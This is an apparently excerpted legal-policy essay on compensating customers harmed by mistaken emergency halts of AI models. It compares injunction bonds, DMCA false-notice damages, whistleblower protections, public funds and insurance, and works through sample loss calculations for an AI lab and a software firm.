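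The rules work badly when the applicant is a safety evaluator with little money, such as a small non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, because only public money could protect both the evaluator and the developer. Suppose an evaluator with $2 million has a court halt a model, which costs the developer $30 million, and the danger turns out not to be real. A US judge might have waived the bond because the evaluator was acting in the public interest, in which case the evaluator would owe nothing and the developer would not be compensated. Under section 945 the evaluator would owe the full $30 million, so it would go bankrupt and the developer would still lose at least $28 million. English judges sometimes accept a limited undertaking from applicants with little money, which protects the evaluator but leaves the developer with most of the loss.

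A compute provider can usually afford a bond, but it may not need a court. If it thought a workload was dangerous, it would probably suspend the customer under its standard terms. It would not have to post security, and the customer would have only weak contractual remedies. A bond requirement for court orders could therefore encourage providers to cut customers off privately. To prevent this, a statute would have to treat a suspension for suspected danger like a halt requested from a court, although that might make providers slower to stop a real attack.

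### Whether a judge could set a bond within hours

Judges can set a bond quickly. In *Coyne-Delany* the company sued on 7 May 1979 and got its order, with a bond, the next day. Choosing a sensible amount is harder. The judge in that case wrongly guessed how long the restraint would last, and the last bond in *Nintendo* was 150 times the first. In an AI halt, the developer might not be in the courtroom to explain its losses.

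A statute could replace the first guess with a formula. If a service bills its customers $500,000 a day and the order can last 14 days, the opening bond would be $7 million. The developer or provider could supply the billing figure in minutes. The formula would understate the losses of customers who earn far more from a model than they pay for it, so a judge would need to review the amount within a few days. The statute should also let any increase in the bond cover losses from the start of the halt. Otherwise, under the *Mead Johnson* rule, only the original bond would cover losses from the first few days.

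The requester also has to raise the money. A large company might arrange a guarantee in a day, but a university researcher probably could not. Rule 65(c) makes security a condition of the order, and waiting for it can be tolerable in a dispute about formula labels but dangerous if a model is attacking a hospital. An AI statute could start the halt at once and give the requester two days to post the bond. If the requester failed, the order could lapse unless an agency found the danger serious enough to take over the application at public expense.

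### Whether bystander customers could claim

A halted developer's customers probably could not claim on an ordinary federal bond. Rule 65(c) protects a "party found to have been wrongfully enjoined or restrained". The customers are not parties, and the order restrains only their supplier. The shops that had ordered Game Genies were in the same position. They lost sales for a year, and the whole $15 million went to Galoob.

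Small differences in wording could change who qualifies. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 65.05* covers "any person" whom an order wrongfully restrains. If a Tennessee court ordered a developer to switch a model off, the developer's customers would have trouble claiming because the order restrained only the developer. They would have a much better claim for the same loss if the court ordered them to stop using the model.

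English courts can include outsiders in an undertaking, but someone has to ask in time. In *SmithKline Beecham v Apotex Europe* (2006), an interim injunction kept a generic drug off the market. After SmithKline lost, related companies that made and supplied the drug tried to claim on the undertaking. The Court of Appeal rejected their claim because the undertaking protected only the defendants. Customers of an AI service would rarely hear about an application in time to ask for protection, so a shutdown statute would have to cover them automatically, as the Defend Trade Secrets Act does for outsiders.

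Including them would also make the bond much larger. The $15 million bond did not quite cover Galoob's own loss, so any payment to the shops would have left Galoob with less. A judge setting a bond for an AI halt would have to estimate the losses of thousands of customers as well as the developer's, and reserve part of the bond for the customers. Otherwise the developer, with better lawyers and a claim ready to file, could take most of the money before many customers knew they could apply.

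## How damages for false notices have worked under the DMCA

A rival that tips off an official instead of applying to a court never has to post a bond, but a right to damages for false notices could make it pay. Congress created such a right in 1998, in section 512(f) of the DMCA, to deter false copyright complaints. In the more than 20 years since, claimants have seldom won, mostly for reasons that would also apply to reports about AI.

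### What a claimant has to prove

Section 512 protects online platforms from copyright claims over material their users post. To keep that protection, a platform must promptly remove material when it gets a valid notice from the copyright owner. If the user sends a counter-notice, the platform restores the material in about two weeks unless the owner sues. A platform that removes material in good faith owes the user nothing, even if the material was lawful. It therefore has little reason to resist a weak notice, just as a company has little reason to resist a weak shutdown order.

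Section 512(f) applies to anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" in a notice that material infringes copyright, or in a counter-notice that the platform removed it by mistake. A user who sues over a notice must show that the statement was false, that it mattered to the platform's decision and that the sender knew it was false. Most claims fail because the user cannot show that the sender knew.

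The user must also show that the platform relied on the false statement and that this caused a loss. If the platform ignored the notice, the user generally has no claim. In March 2026 a California court applied these requirements more leniently to a counter-notice, because a copyright owner who receives one must sue quickly to keep the material offline. The law professor Eric Goldman doubts this distinction in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026), because a takedown notice can also force its target into court.

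Only the alleged infringer, a copyright owner or the platform can sue over a false notice, so people who wanted to watch a deleted video cannot. One judge in Mississippi rejected most of a man's claims because the notices had targeted his company's content rather than his own. An AI statute that copied this list would exclude bystander customers, because nobody accuses them of anything.

A successful claimant can recover the loss it proves, plus costs and legal fees. A federal court in Texas held in September 2026 that section 512(f) does not authorise injunctions, so the section offers little help against someone who keeps sending false notices.

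### How courts came to require actual knowledge

Diebold, a maker of electronic voting machines, was the first company to lose a section 512(f) case, according to *Voting Machine Company Liable for Damages, Costs in Landmark Ruling* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented the claimants. Diebold had sent dozens of letters to internet providers to get leaked company emails taken offline. In September 2004 a California judge ruled that publishing some of the emails was fair use, which allows limited copying for purposes such as criticism. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Holds Diebold Liable for Misleading DMCA Takedown Notices* (2004) explains that, under the judge's test, a sender was liable if it knew or should have known that its claim was false. Diebold settled for $125,000.

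The "should have known" test lasted two months, until the Ninth Circuit decided *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America Inc* (2004). The film industry's trade association had complained about a website that advertised full-length films for download. The site's owner argued that the association should have tried to download one before complaining. The court held that an honest belief that the site was infringing was enough, even if that belief was unreasonable.

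In *Lenz v. Universal*, the same court added a duty for copyright owners to consider fair use before sending a notice, but did not make them liable for honestly reaching the wrong conclusion. Stephanie Lenz had posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal Music got YouTube to remove it. The court accepted that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A sender is wilfully blind if it thinks its claim is very probably false and deliberately avoids finding out. The court also allowed Lenz to seek nominal damages, a token sum for harm she could not put a figure on. The parties settled confidentially.

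A sender can meet the DMCA's requirement to consider fair use with very little effort. In 2023 a public-access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube three notices about 15 clips of city meetings that a volunteer news group, Channel 781, had posted. YouTube disabled the group's whole account days before a local election. The station employee who sent the notices had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled for the station, holding that the law does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". The judge also considered it irrelevant whether the station wanted to censor the group, according to Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*. EFF, which represents Channel 781, plans to appeal.

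Wilful blindness is easier to prove if the sender has ignored repeated warnings. Goldman's *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!* describes a dispute over stickers for car dashboards. A company kept getting Amazon to remove a competitor's stickers, and Amazon kept restoring them after the competitor objected. In 2021 a Florida judge found that a notice sent in August 2018 was negligent and "bordering on reckless", and that one sent on 1 November was reckless. But the company became liable only with its notice of 19 November, because by then Amazon had restored the listing three times and the company still had not asked why.

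### What claimants have won

In *How Have Section 512(f) Cases Fared Since 2017?*, Goldman found at least 25 cases between January 2017 and April 2019 that mentioned section 512(f). More than half of the opinions did not analyse it in any depth. Goldman knew of no claimant who had won on the merits in that period, and of only two who had won a final ruling since 1998. The count excludes settlements, some of which probably favoured claimants.

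More claimants have won since then, though mostly by default, meaning the defendant did not contest the case. The table shows court awards and, for *Doeman*, a magistrate judge's recommended award.

| Case | How the claimant won | For the loss | For costs and legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automattic v. Steiner* (2015) | Default | Under $3,000 | About $22,000 |
| *Signal 23 v. Anthony* (2020) | Default | $35,000 | Not reported |
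| *Alper v. Day to Day Imports* (2021) | Trial | $396.95 | Left for a later decision |
| *Viral DRM*, eight cases (2025) | Default | $16 in total | Not reported |
| *Imposter Pastor v. Oliver* (2025) | Default | $12,000 | $34,000 |
| *Doeman v. George* (2026) | Default | $360.63 | About $18,700 |
| *Pandvil v. Pino* (2026) | Default | $501,000 | $10,000 |

*Automattic v. Steiner* was the first case in which a court awarded damages under the DMCA's section on false notices. A group called Straight Pride UK had answered a student journalist's questions and then used a copyright notice to get the resulting blog post removed. The student and Automattic, the company that hosted the blog, recovered the value of their time and Automattic's legal fees. The court refused to award anything for harm to reputation, emotional distress or chilled speech, according to Finnegan, a law firm.

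*Pandvil* is an outlier. The defendant used false notices to remove a lucrative island from the video game *Fortnite*, and the court accepted the claimant's figures without challenge. But the case shows that a business with steady, recorded revenue can prove a large loss, which is encouraging for an AI developer.

### Why so few claims succeed

Claimants rarely have evidence of what the sender was thinking, so the easiest cases are those in which the sender confesses. After the games company Bungie had one of Nicholas Minor's YouTube videos removed, Minor posed as a Bungie employee and sent 96 false notices against other fans. He later admitted it, and Bungie won in 2024, according to Goldman's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024). A rival that sent officials a false report about an AI model would probably have a lawyer and say much less.

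Most claimants can also prove only a small loss. The sticker seller won after a three-day trial and three years of litigation, but the notice that broke the law had kept its listing offline for only five days. It earned about $70 a day from the stickers. In the *Viral DRM* cases, a company that enforces copyright in storm videos asked for at least $2,500 in each case. The judge awarded $1 for each false counter-notice because YouTube had never put the videos back, as Goldman explains in *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?*

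Many defendants never appear in court, so plaintiffs win more easily but have more trouble collecting damages. Goldman expects that the record label in *Doeman* will never collect its $19,000. False reports about AI could come from anonymous accounts or from abroad, where a US judgment is hard to enforce.

Section 512(f) can leave victims worse off, because many courts hold that it displaces state-law claims, such as those for deliberately interfering with someone's business. Judges in Minnesota and Oregon applied this rule in 2026. An AI statute should expressly preserve state claims, because customers might otherwise lose a claim that would have worked and be left with one they can seldom use.

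The Copyright Office's small-claims tribunal, the Copyright Claims Board, is a cheaper place to bring disputes over false notices, but it helps only a little. According to the Board's *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim*, the tribunal cannot award a fixed sum and only hears claims against people living in the United States.

### The case for protecting honest senders

Internet companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that section 512(f) was "completely toothless", while copyright owners said it was a real deterrent. The Office's *Section 512 Report* (May 2020) could not settle the question because nobody knows how many notices are false. One study of six months of takedown requests found that about 4% targeted content that clearly did not match the work in question, and nearly a third were questionable in some way. Most of these could have been mistakes or incomplete notices, which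 section 512(f) does not cover.

Even if only a tiny share of takedown requests were lies, they would far outnumber the successful claims for damages. In one month in early 2016, copyright owners asked Google to remove more than 80 million web pages from its search results. If one request in 10,000 was a lie, Google alone received more than 8,000 false requests that month.

The Copyright Office nevertheless supported the knowledge requirement. Congress had used objective tests elsewhere in the DMCA, so it presumably meant something different here. The office also warned that a lower standard could deter people from sending legitimate notices. If Congress wanted to reach careless senders, the office suggested adding liability for "reckless disregard" of accuracy, perhaps with a lighter penalty than for lying. A month later, the U.S. Copyright Office (2020) told two senators that Congress should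 consider reforming section 512(f) and look for broader ways to deter abusive copyright claims.

The argument for protecting honest senders is stronger for AI than for copyright, because an unreported AI danger mostly harms other people, while a copyright owner who is too nervous to send a notice mostly harms itself.

### Knowing, reckless or careless

Suppose three people separately tell officials that a model has copied itself to outside servers, and all three are wrong. The first forged the logs. The second received them from an anonymous account, suspected they were forged, and passed them on without saying so because a halt would help their employer. The third misread genuine logs at the end of a long shift.

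The forger is the only one sure to be covered by a statute limited to knowing falsehoods. Customers might hold the second person liable by proving wilful blindness, but the sticker case suggests that a court could excuse several such reports first. A recklessness standard would cover both. A negligence standard would also cover the tired analyst, the kind of person officials need to hear from.

Recklessness is probably the best standard if the statute defines it narrowly, as seriously doubting a factual claim and hiding that doubt. Someone who writes "I could not verify these logs" would then owe nothing if the logs turned out to be false. Reporters could protect themselves by being candid, and officials would get better information. The definition should exclude predictions and opinions about how serious a danger is.

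An AI statute should penalise false statements rather than failure to complete required steps. In *Lenz*, the US government objected that the court's approach could make a copyright owner liable for failing to consider fair use even if the material did infringe. A mandatory checklist in an AI statute could similarly punish someone whose warning was true.

### Reports to the government

Copyright notices go to private companies, but a report that leads to an emergency halt usually goes to officials, and the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for restrictions on truckers, even though their publicity was deceptive. But in *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Court refused complete immunity to a man sued for libel over letters to Ronald Reagan about a candidate for federal prosecutor.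 Congress could therefore make people pay damages for lying to officials, and probably for reckless falsehoods. Liability for carelessness would be much more open to challenge.

Aviation law offers a closer model than the DMCA. Since 2001, airlines that report security threats to federal authorities have been immune from civil claims unless they knew the report was false or were reckless about its truth. In 2004, Air Wisconsin warned officials that a pilot it was about to dismiss was mentally unstable and might be armed, and the officials removed him from a flight. A jury awarded him more than $1 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2014, holding that an inaccuracy can remove this immunity only if the truth would probably have mattered to a reasonable security officer. An AI statute could use the same test, so that a reporter who got a minor detail wrong would not have to compensate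 thousands of customers.

Whistleblower laws offer only limited protection here. California's SB 53 stops large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report serious dangers, but it does not stop customers from suing those staff. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, and requires member states to penalise those who knowingly report false information. Germany also makes whistleblowers pay for harm caused by grossly negligent false reports.

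Honest reporters also need protection from the cost of being sued. A New York judge ruled for the sender of a copyright notice after a trial in August 2025, but refused to make the claimant pay the sender's legal fees, partly because the case had been close. Goldman's *In 512(f), the "F" Stands for "Futility"* notes that the sender's own lawyer had also increased the costs. A safety researcher who reports truthfully could face the same bills. An AI statute could require claimants to produce some evidence of dishonesty at the outset, and to pay the reporter's fees if they have none.

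That requirement would be unfair if the government kept the report secret. A judge could read it privately and release the reporter's name only if there was good evidence of a lie. The government could instead pay customers from a fund and pursue the liar itself. For businesses that repeatedly abuse copyright notices, the Copyright Office preferred government enforcement to "hundreds or thousands of individual lawsuits", even lawsuits with larger fixed damages.

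### Actual losses or a fixed sum

A fixed sum would help customers whose losses are small or hard to prove. At $500 a day, the sticker seller would have received $2,500 for its five days offline instead of about $350 in lost profit. A small firm could also estimate its award before hiring a lawyer.

A sum per chip-hour looks more precise than a daily sum but covers fewer customers. At $5 per chip-hour, a laboratory that lost 1,000 chips for two days would get $240,000, and a start-up that lost eight would get $1,920. A software firm that pays for access to a model would get nothing, because it rents no chips. A daily sum would cover all of them, though a hobbyist would get as much as a hospital. Customers with larger losses could be allowed to prove them and claim the rest, as with payments from a public fund.

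Fixed sums add up when a halt affects many people. If 10,000 customers lost service for five days, paying each of them $500 a day would cost $25 million. One marketing company was ordered to pay $925 million, calculated at $500 for each unlawful phone call. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to reconsider that award because the total might violate the Constitution. An AI statute could avoid this problem by capping the total.

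The First Amendment may also limit who has to pay a fixed sum. In libel cases about matters of public concern, the Supreme Court allows damages without proof of loss only if the speaker lied or was reckless about the truth. A court might apply the same rule to reports about dangerous AI, which is another reason not to combine fixed sums with a negligence standard.

### Reports written by AI

Software already sends copyright notices in bulk. A Google lawyer told the Copyright Office that one fraudulent sender's automated submissions accounted for more than half of the notices the company received in one week. AI could make it just as easy to send false reports about models, and could also generate realistic logs to support them.

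The knowledge requirement works badly if no person reads the report. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that monitors competitors' models, and the agent sends officials a false warning. The company did not know the warning was false, because nobody there had seen it. It is unclear how copyright law's knowledge requirement applies to automated notices, and the Copyright Office regretted that the *Lenz* court had not addressed them directly.

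Judges may be becoming less tolerant of senders who do not look at the material in question. In the California case from March 2026, a lawyer had allegedly sent counter-notices for 17 videos without watching them, and the judge allowed a claim of wilful blindness to proceed. Goldman observes that copyright owners send huge numbers of automated notices without reviewing the material and have not faced the same consequences.

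An AI statute could require a named person to confirm that they have examined the evidence before officials treat a report as grounds for a halt. Anyone who confirmed this without looking at the evidence would knowingly be making a false statement, which is much easier to prove than what they believed about the model. Officials should still be free to investigate unsigned or automated warnings, because some will be true.

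### Halts that false-notice damages cannot reach

No version of this right would compensate customers for a mistake that a reporter made honestly and carefully. If the reporter believed the evidence and had good reason to, making them pay would impose strict liability for warning the government. The reporter who triggered the June 2026 shutdown seems to have told the truth.

A false-notice claim also would not cover an official's own error. Suppose a researcher accurately reports that a model wrote working attack code during a test, and an official misreads this as an attack in progress and orders a halt. The customers could not bring a false-notice claim against either of them, because the researcher said nothing false and the official was mistaken but did not lie. The same is true if the official understands the report correctly but has no legal power to order the halt.

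A rival might falsely accuse one account holder of planning an attack, and an official might respond by shutting down the whole model. The rival would then argue that the official caused most of the losses. A statute could make the rival liable for any response it should have foreseen. But if officials already had enough genuine evidence to order the same halt, customers would have no claim against the rival, because the lie would have made no difference.

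## Calculating a customer's loss and what each design would pay

A lab rents 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to train a model. Officials suspect another customer in the same data centre of running a dangerous system and issue an emergency order that shuts the whole building for 18 days, about as long as customers went without Fable 5 in June 2026. The suspicion turns out to be wrong. The lab is a bystander customer, and in this example its provider keeps billing it throughout the halt.

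### The idle chips and the repeated work

The lab loses 18 days × 24 hours × 1,000 chips = 432,000 GPU-hours. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, it pays $1,296,000 for chips it can't use. It saved its last checkpoint six hours before the halt, so it also has to repeat 6,000 GPU-hours of work, which costs another $18,000.

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* listed the H100, a widely rented NVIDIA chip, at $3.10 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, the idle chips cost $1,339,200 and the repeated work cost $18,600. If the lab had rented the newer B200, at $6.94 an hour, the idle chips alone would have cost almost $3 million.

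Prices for the same chip vary widely by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, a difference of about $341,000 over 432,000 hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a B200 price of $9.52 on 28 November, which would add more than $1.1 million to the claim. A statute that based compensation on the market price would have to name an index, or customers would choose whichever was highest.

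Invoices would avoid most of that argument. Suppose the lab's reservation ends on the day it expected to finish training, and the provider has promised the chips to someone else. To finish the run, the lab has to rent another 438,000 GPU-hours at the advertised $3.53, which costs $1,546,140. That bill is its entire computing loss: $1,339,200 for the idle chips, $18,600 for the repeated work and $188,340 because the replacement chips cost more. If the lab claimed the whole bill and also claimed for the idle chips, it would be claiming for the same computing twice.

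How the provider bills affects the loss even more than the price does. If the provider waives its charge for the 18 days, the lab's loss falls to $206,940. Standard cloud terms leave it unclear whether customers must pay for hours when their computing is halted, so whoever assesses the claim should ask the provider what it charged.

The lab can prove all these items fairly easily. The provider's logs show when the machines stopped, the checkpoint file records when the lab saved it, and the invoices show what the replacement chips cost.

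### The delayed contract

The lab had agreed to deliver the finished model to a client for $4 million, and it will now be 18 days and six hours late. If the client accepts the model late, the lab loses only the use of the $4 million for that time, which is worth $16,000 at 8% annual interest. Any late-delivery penalty in the contract would be just as easy to prove.

If the client cancels, the lab loses its profit on the deal. Suppose the lab would have spent another $2.5 million on staff and servers to serve the client, which it now saves. Its lost profit is $1.5 million, less anything it earns by selling the model to someone else.

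This part of the claim is harder to prove. The lab must show that the client left because of the delay, and that the model would have been ready and good enough without the halt. Training runs sometimes produce disappointing models, and the client may already have wanted to leave. A letter in which the client gives the delay as its reason for cancelling would help, as would test results showing that the model was progressing as planned when the halt began.

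Claims about clients the lab had not yet signed, or about its lead over competitors, are mostly speculation. Legion LegalTech made such a claim when it argued that it could never regain lost ground. A scheme that aims to pay quickly should exclude such claims, because assessing them would take longer than everything else combined.

If the client does cancel and the lab can prove why, the lab's total loss is $3,046,140, about half of it computing and half lost profit.

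### What the lab should have done to limit its loss

US courts generally refuse compensation for losses that a claimant could have avoided with reasonable effort, so they would expect the lab to look for other chips. If it had found 1,000 H100s at $3.53 on the fifth day, its computing loss would have been the same, but the model would have been only about four days late and the client might have stayed. If the lab never looked, a court could refuse to award the $1.5 million.

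Whether the lab could have found any chips depends on when the halt happened. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so a search in March might have failed. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A halt to a large provider could also cause a shortage, because all its displaced customers would look for chips at once.

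The lab could move its work only if it had a copy of its checkpoint outside the halted building. Without one, it would have to repeat almost $3 million of work if the halt came 40 days into the run. Storing a five-terabyte copy with another provider costs roughly $100 a month at ordinary cloud prices. The usual rule on avoidable losses mainly concerns what claimants do after the harm begins, so a statute should expressly exclude compensation for work lost because the customer kept no outside copy.

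More frequent checkpoints would save much less. Suppose each one pauses training for a minute, which wastes about $52 of chip time. Checkpointing every hour instead of every six hours then costs an extra $1,033 a day. It cuts the average lost work from three hours to half an hour, which saves $7,750 per interruption. Hourly checkpoints are therefore worthwhile if interruptions happen more than about once every seven and a half days.

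Hardware failures will probably interrupt training more often than emergency halts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a lab with 1,000 chips would have one about every two days. Because of these interruptions, the lab should have been saving its progress hourly, so a statute could reasonably limit payment for repeated work to an hour or two. This would reduce the lab's claim by only about $15,000, too little to justify a long dispute.

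### A customer that only uses a model

A software firm that pays a developer for access to a model, and rents no chips itself, has a different kind of loss. It pays for each token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Silicon Data's index of token prices was $0.65 per million on 21 November 2026, down from $0.79 a week earlier. At $0.65, a firm that uses two billion tokens a day pays $1,300 a day. It doesn't pay while the model is halted, so it saves $23,400 over 18 days.

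The firm loses money because it has to replace the model. Suppose its engineers need three days to adapt the product to another model, at a cost of $20,000 in overtime. The firm loses $30,000 in sales over those days but saves $3,900 on tokens, a net loss of $26,100. For the remaining 15 days, the replacement costs twice as much as the original, which adds $19,500. The total loss is $65,600. The firm can prove the overtime and the replacement's extra cost, $39,500 in all, with payroll records and invoices, and can estimate the lost sales from its sales in previous weeks.

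A scheme based on computing prices would treat this firm badly. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged, and attributes the plunge to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Payments linked to these prices would have grown for customers who rent chips and shrunk for software firms, even though businesses were using AI more.

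### What recent cloud outages have cost

Ordinary cloud failures offer some evidence of what interruptions cost. On 20 October 2025, AWS services failed for much of the day after two automated systems tried to update the same data at once, as Actuarial Review explained. Analysts soon published loss estimates, but they were measuring different things.

Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, put US companies' losses from the AWS outage at $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). Its analysis used its own monitoring, which showed a severe failure lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes and then a patchier one lasting 7.5 hours. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* notes that the failure also hit companies outside the affected region, because many of AWS's global services depend on that region. Monitoring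 is better evidence of when services failed than of how much money each company lost.

CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk, estimated insured losses alone at $38 million to $581 million. It used a model of insurers' portfolios and estimated that the outage affected more than 2,000 large organisations and perhaps 70,000 organisations in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. The top of its range is 15 times the bottom, even though the outage had already ended.

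The design agency Tenscope estimated that Amazon itself lost $72.8 million an hour, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour*. That is almost exactly Amazon's 2024 sales of $638 billion divided by the hours in a year, so Tenscope probably assumed that Amazon sold nothing during the outage. The estimate is much too high, since parts of Amazon kept working and many shoppers could come back later. The article also repeats a $5.4 billion estimate of Fortune 500 companies' losses in the earlier CrowdStrike outage, but gives no method for it.

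The length of an outage is a poor measure of a customer's loss. Moody's examined more than 570 service providers after the AWS failure and found that 38% had recovered within five hours and 79% within 12, according to Zywave (2025). Moody's cautioned that a company does not necessarily lose revenue the whole time its systems are down.

These estimates also cannot simply be scaled up to a longer halt, because after a day or two many customers would have switched to another service, while others would have begun to lose clients permanently. Extending Parametrix's range of about $50 million to $64 million an hour over 18 days gives $21 billion to $28 billion, but this ignores both effects. A government could not use the AWS figures to decide how large a compensation fund should be.

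### Whether insurance covers a government-ordered halt

Business-interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses while it cannot operate. It usually would not cover an emergency halt, because traditional policies normally require physical damage to property. Many also cover government orders that close off a building, but usually only if damage nearby led to the order. Most US courts rejected claims for pandemic closures because the virus had not physically damaged anything, and claims over an order to switch off working chips would probably fail for the same reason.

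Cyber insurance covers interruptions from attacks and often from technical failures, sometimes including failures at a cloud supplier. A provider that halts computing to obey an order has suffered neither an attack nor a technical failure. Many policies also exclude government seizures or shutdowns, although some cover a shutdown that a regulator orders after a security breach. Customers should assume they have no cover unless the policy expressly includes government orders.

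Even when a policy applies, it often pays nothing for an initial waiting period. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, reported that the AWS outage lasted 15 hours, so a 12-hour wait would have removed most of a customer's claim. The same wait would remove less than 3% of a claim for an 18-day halt. Coyer and Alafriz also found that insurance and contracts provide little relief in widespread outages, and that small firms have little power to negotiate better terms.

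Parametric insurance is more promising. It pays automatically when a measured event occurs, such as a cloud region going offline. Parametrix's policies for the AWS region that failed usually have a waiting period of at least three hours, though for some it is only one hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage could cost US businesses up to £560m*. A policy that paid whenever a service was unavailable, for any reason, could cover a halt. A public fund should deduct any such insurance payment from what it pays the customer.

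### What each design would pay

The table shows what each design would pay the lab and the software firm, assuming the same halt hit both. The lab lost $3,046,140 and the firm $65,600.

| Design | Lab | Share of lab's loss | Software firm | Share of firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public funds, direct loss only | $1,546,140 | 51% | $39,500 | 60% |
| Public funds with a 75% advance | $1,159,605 first, $386,535 later | 51% | $29,625 first, $9,875 later | 60% |
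| Shared $500,000 bond | $100,000 | 3% | About $2,150 | 3% |
| False-notice damages, knowledge proved | $3,046,140 | 100% | $65,600 | 100% |
| False-notice damages, knowledge not proved | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| Fixed sum of $500 a day | $9,000 | 0.3% | $9,000 | 14% |

Direct loss means money the customer wasted or had to spend because of the halt, so it excludes the lab's cancelled contract and the firm's lost sales. The advance does not change the total, but it creates a risk of overpayment. If the provider waived its bill after the lab had received the advance, the lab's direct loss would fall to $206,940 and the lab would owe the fund $952,665. The fund should settle with the provider whether the bill will be waived before paying.

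The bond figures assume that the lab's loss is a fifth of all proven losses and that the court divides the money in proportion to them. Each claimant then receives about 3.3 cents per dollar lost. The figures also assume that the statute lets bystanders claim on the bond. Under the ordinary federal rule, the lab and the software firm would probably get nothing.

Few customers would collect the generous false-notice damages shown in the table. Suppose a lawsuit costs $400,000, which the customer recovers only if it wins. Suing makes financial sense for the lab if its chance of winning is above about 12%. The software firm would need a chance of about 86%, because it has much less to gain. Both figures assume that the person who sent the notice can pay.

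The fixed sum is the only payment that doesn't depend on what the customer lost. It gives the software firm a useful amount and the lab almost nothing. A payment of $5 per GPU-hour would instead give the lab $2,160,000, well above its direct loss, and the software firm nothing.

### Paying customers first and recovering the money from a liar

A hybrid could combine the speed of public funds with full damages from anyone who lied. Suppose the halt began when a rival of the suspected customer sent officials forged logs. The fund advances the lab $1,159,605 within 30 days and pays the remaining $386,535 after checking the lab's invoices.

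A year later, investigators trace the forged logs to the rival. The statute lets the government sue the rival for the $1,546,140 the fund paid the lab, and the lab can sue the rival for its $1.5 million in lost profit. If the rival can pay both, taxpayers get their money back and the lab recovers its whole loss.

If the rival has only $2 million, the statute has to specify who gets paid first. If the government is paid first, taxpayers recover everything and the lab gets $453,860, leaving it more than $1 million short. If the lab is paid first, it recovers its full loss, and taxpayers recover $500,000 and bear the other $1,046,140. Paying customers first fits the scheme's purpose better, because the government can absorb the shortfall much more easily than a small company can. The government would still have to pursue liars when it expected to recover little, or the scheme would deter them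 less.

If the report was an honest mistake, or nobody can prove otherwise, the lab keeps the $1,546,140 and bears the loss of its contract, and taxpayers bear the rest. The lab is no worse off than under public compensation alone, and the person who gave an honest warning owes nothing.

The amount a customer can still recover also affects whether it helps expose a lie. With $1.5 million at stake, the lab has good reason to give investigators its records and bring its own case. The software firm has only $26,100 left to recover and would probably leave the matter to the government. But the agency that believed the forged logs should not control the government's case, because blaming the rival would draw attention away from the agency's failure to check them. Congress could give control to the Justice Department or to an independent reviewer with access to the agency's files.
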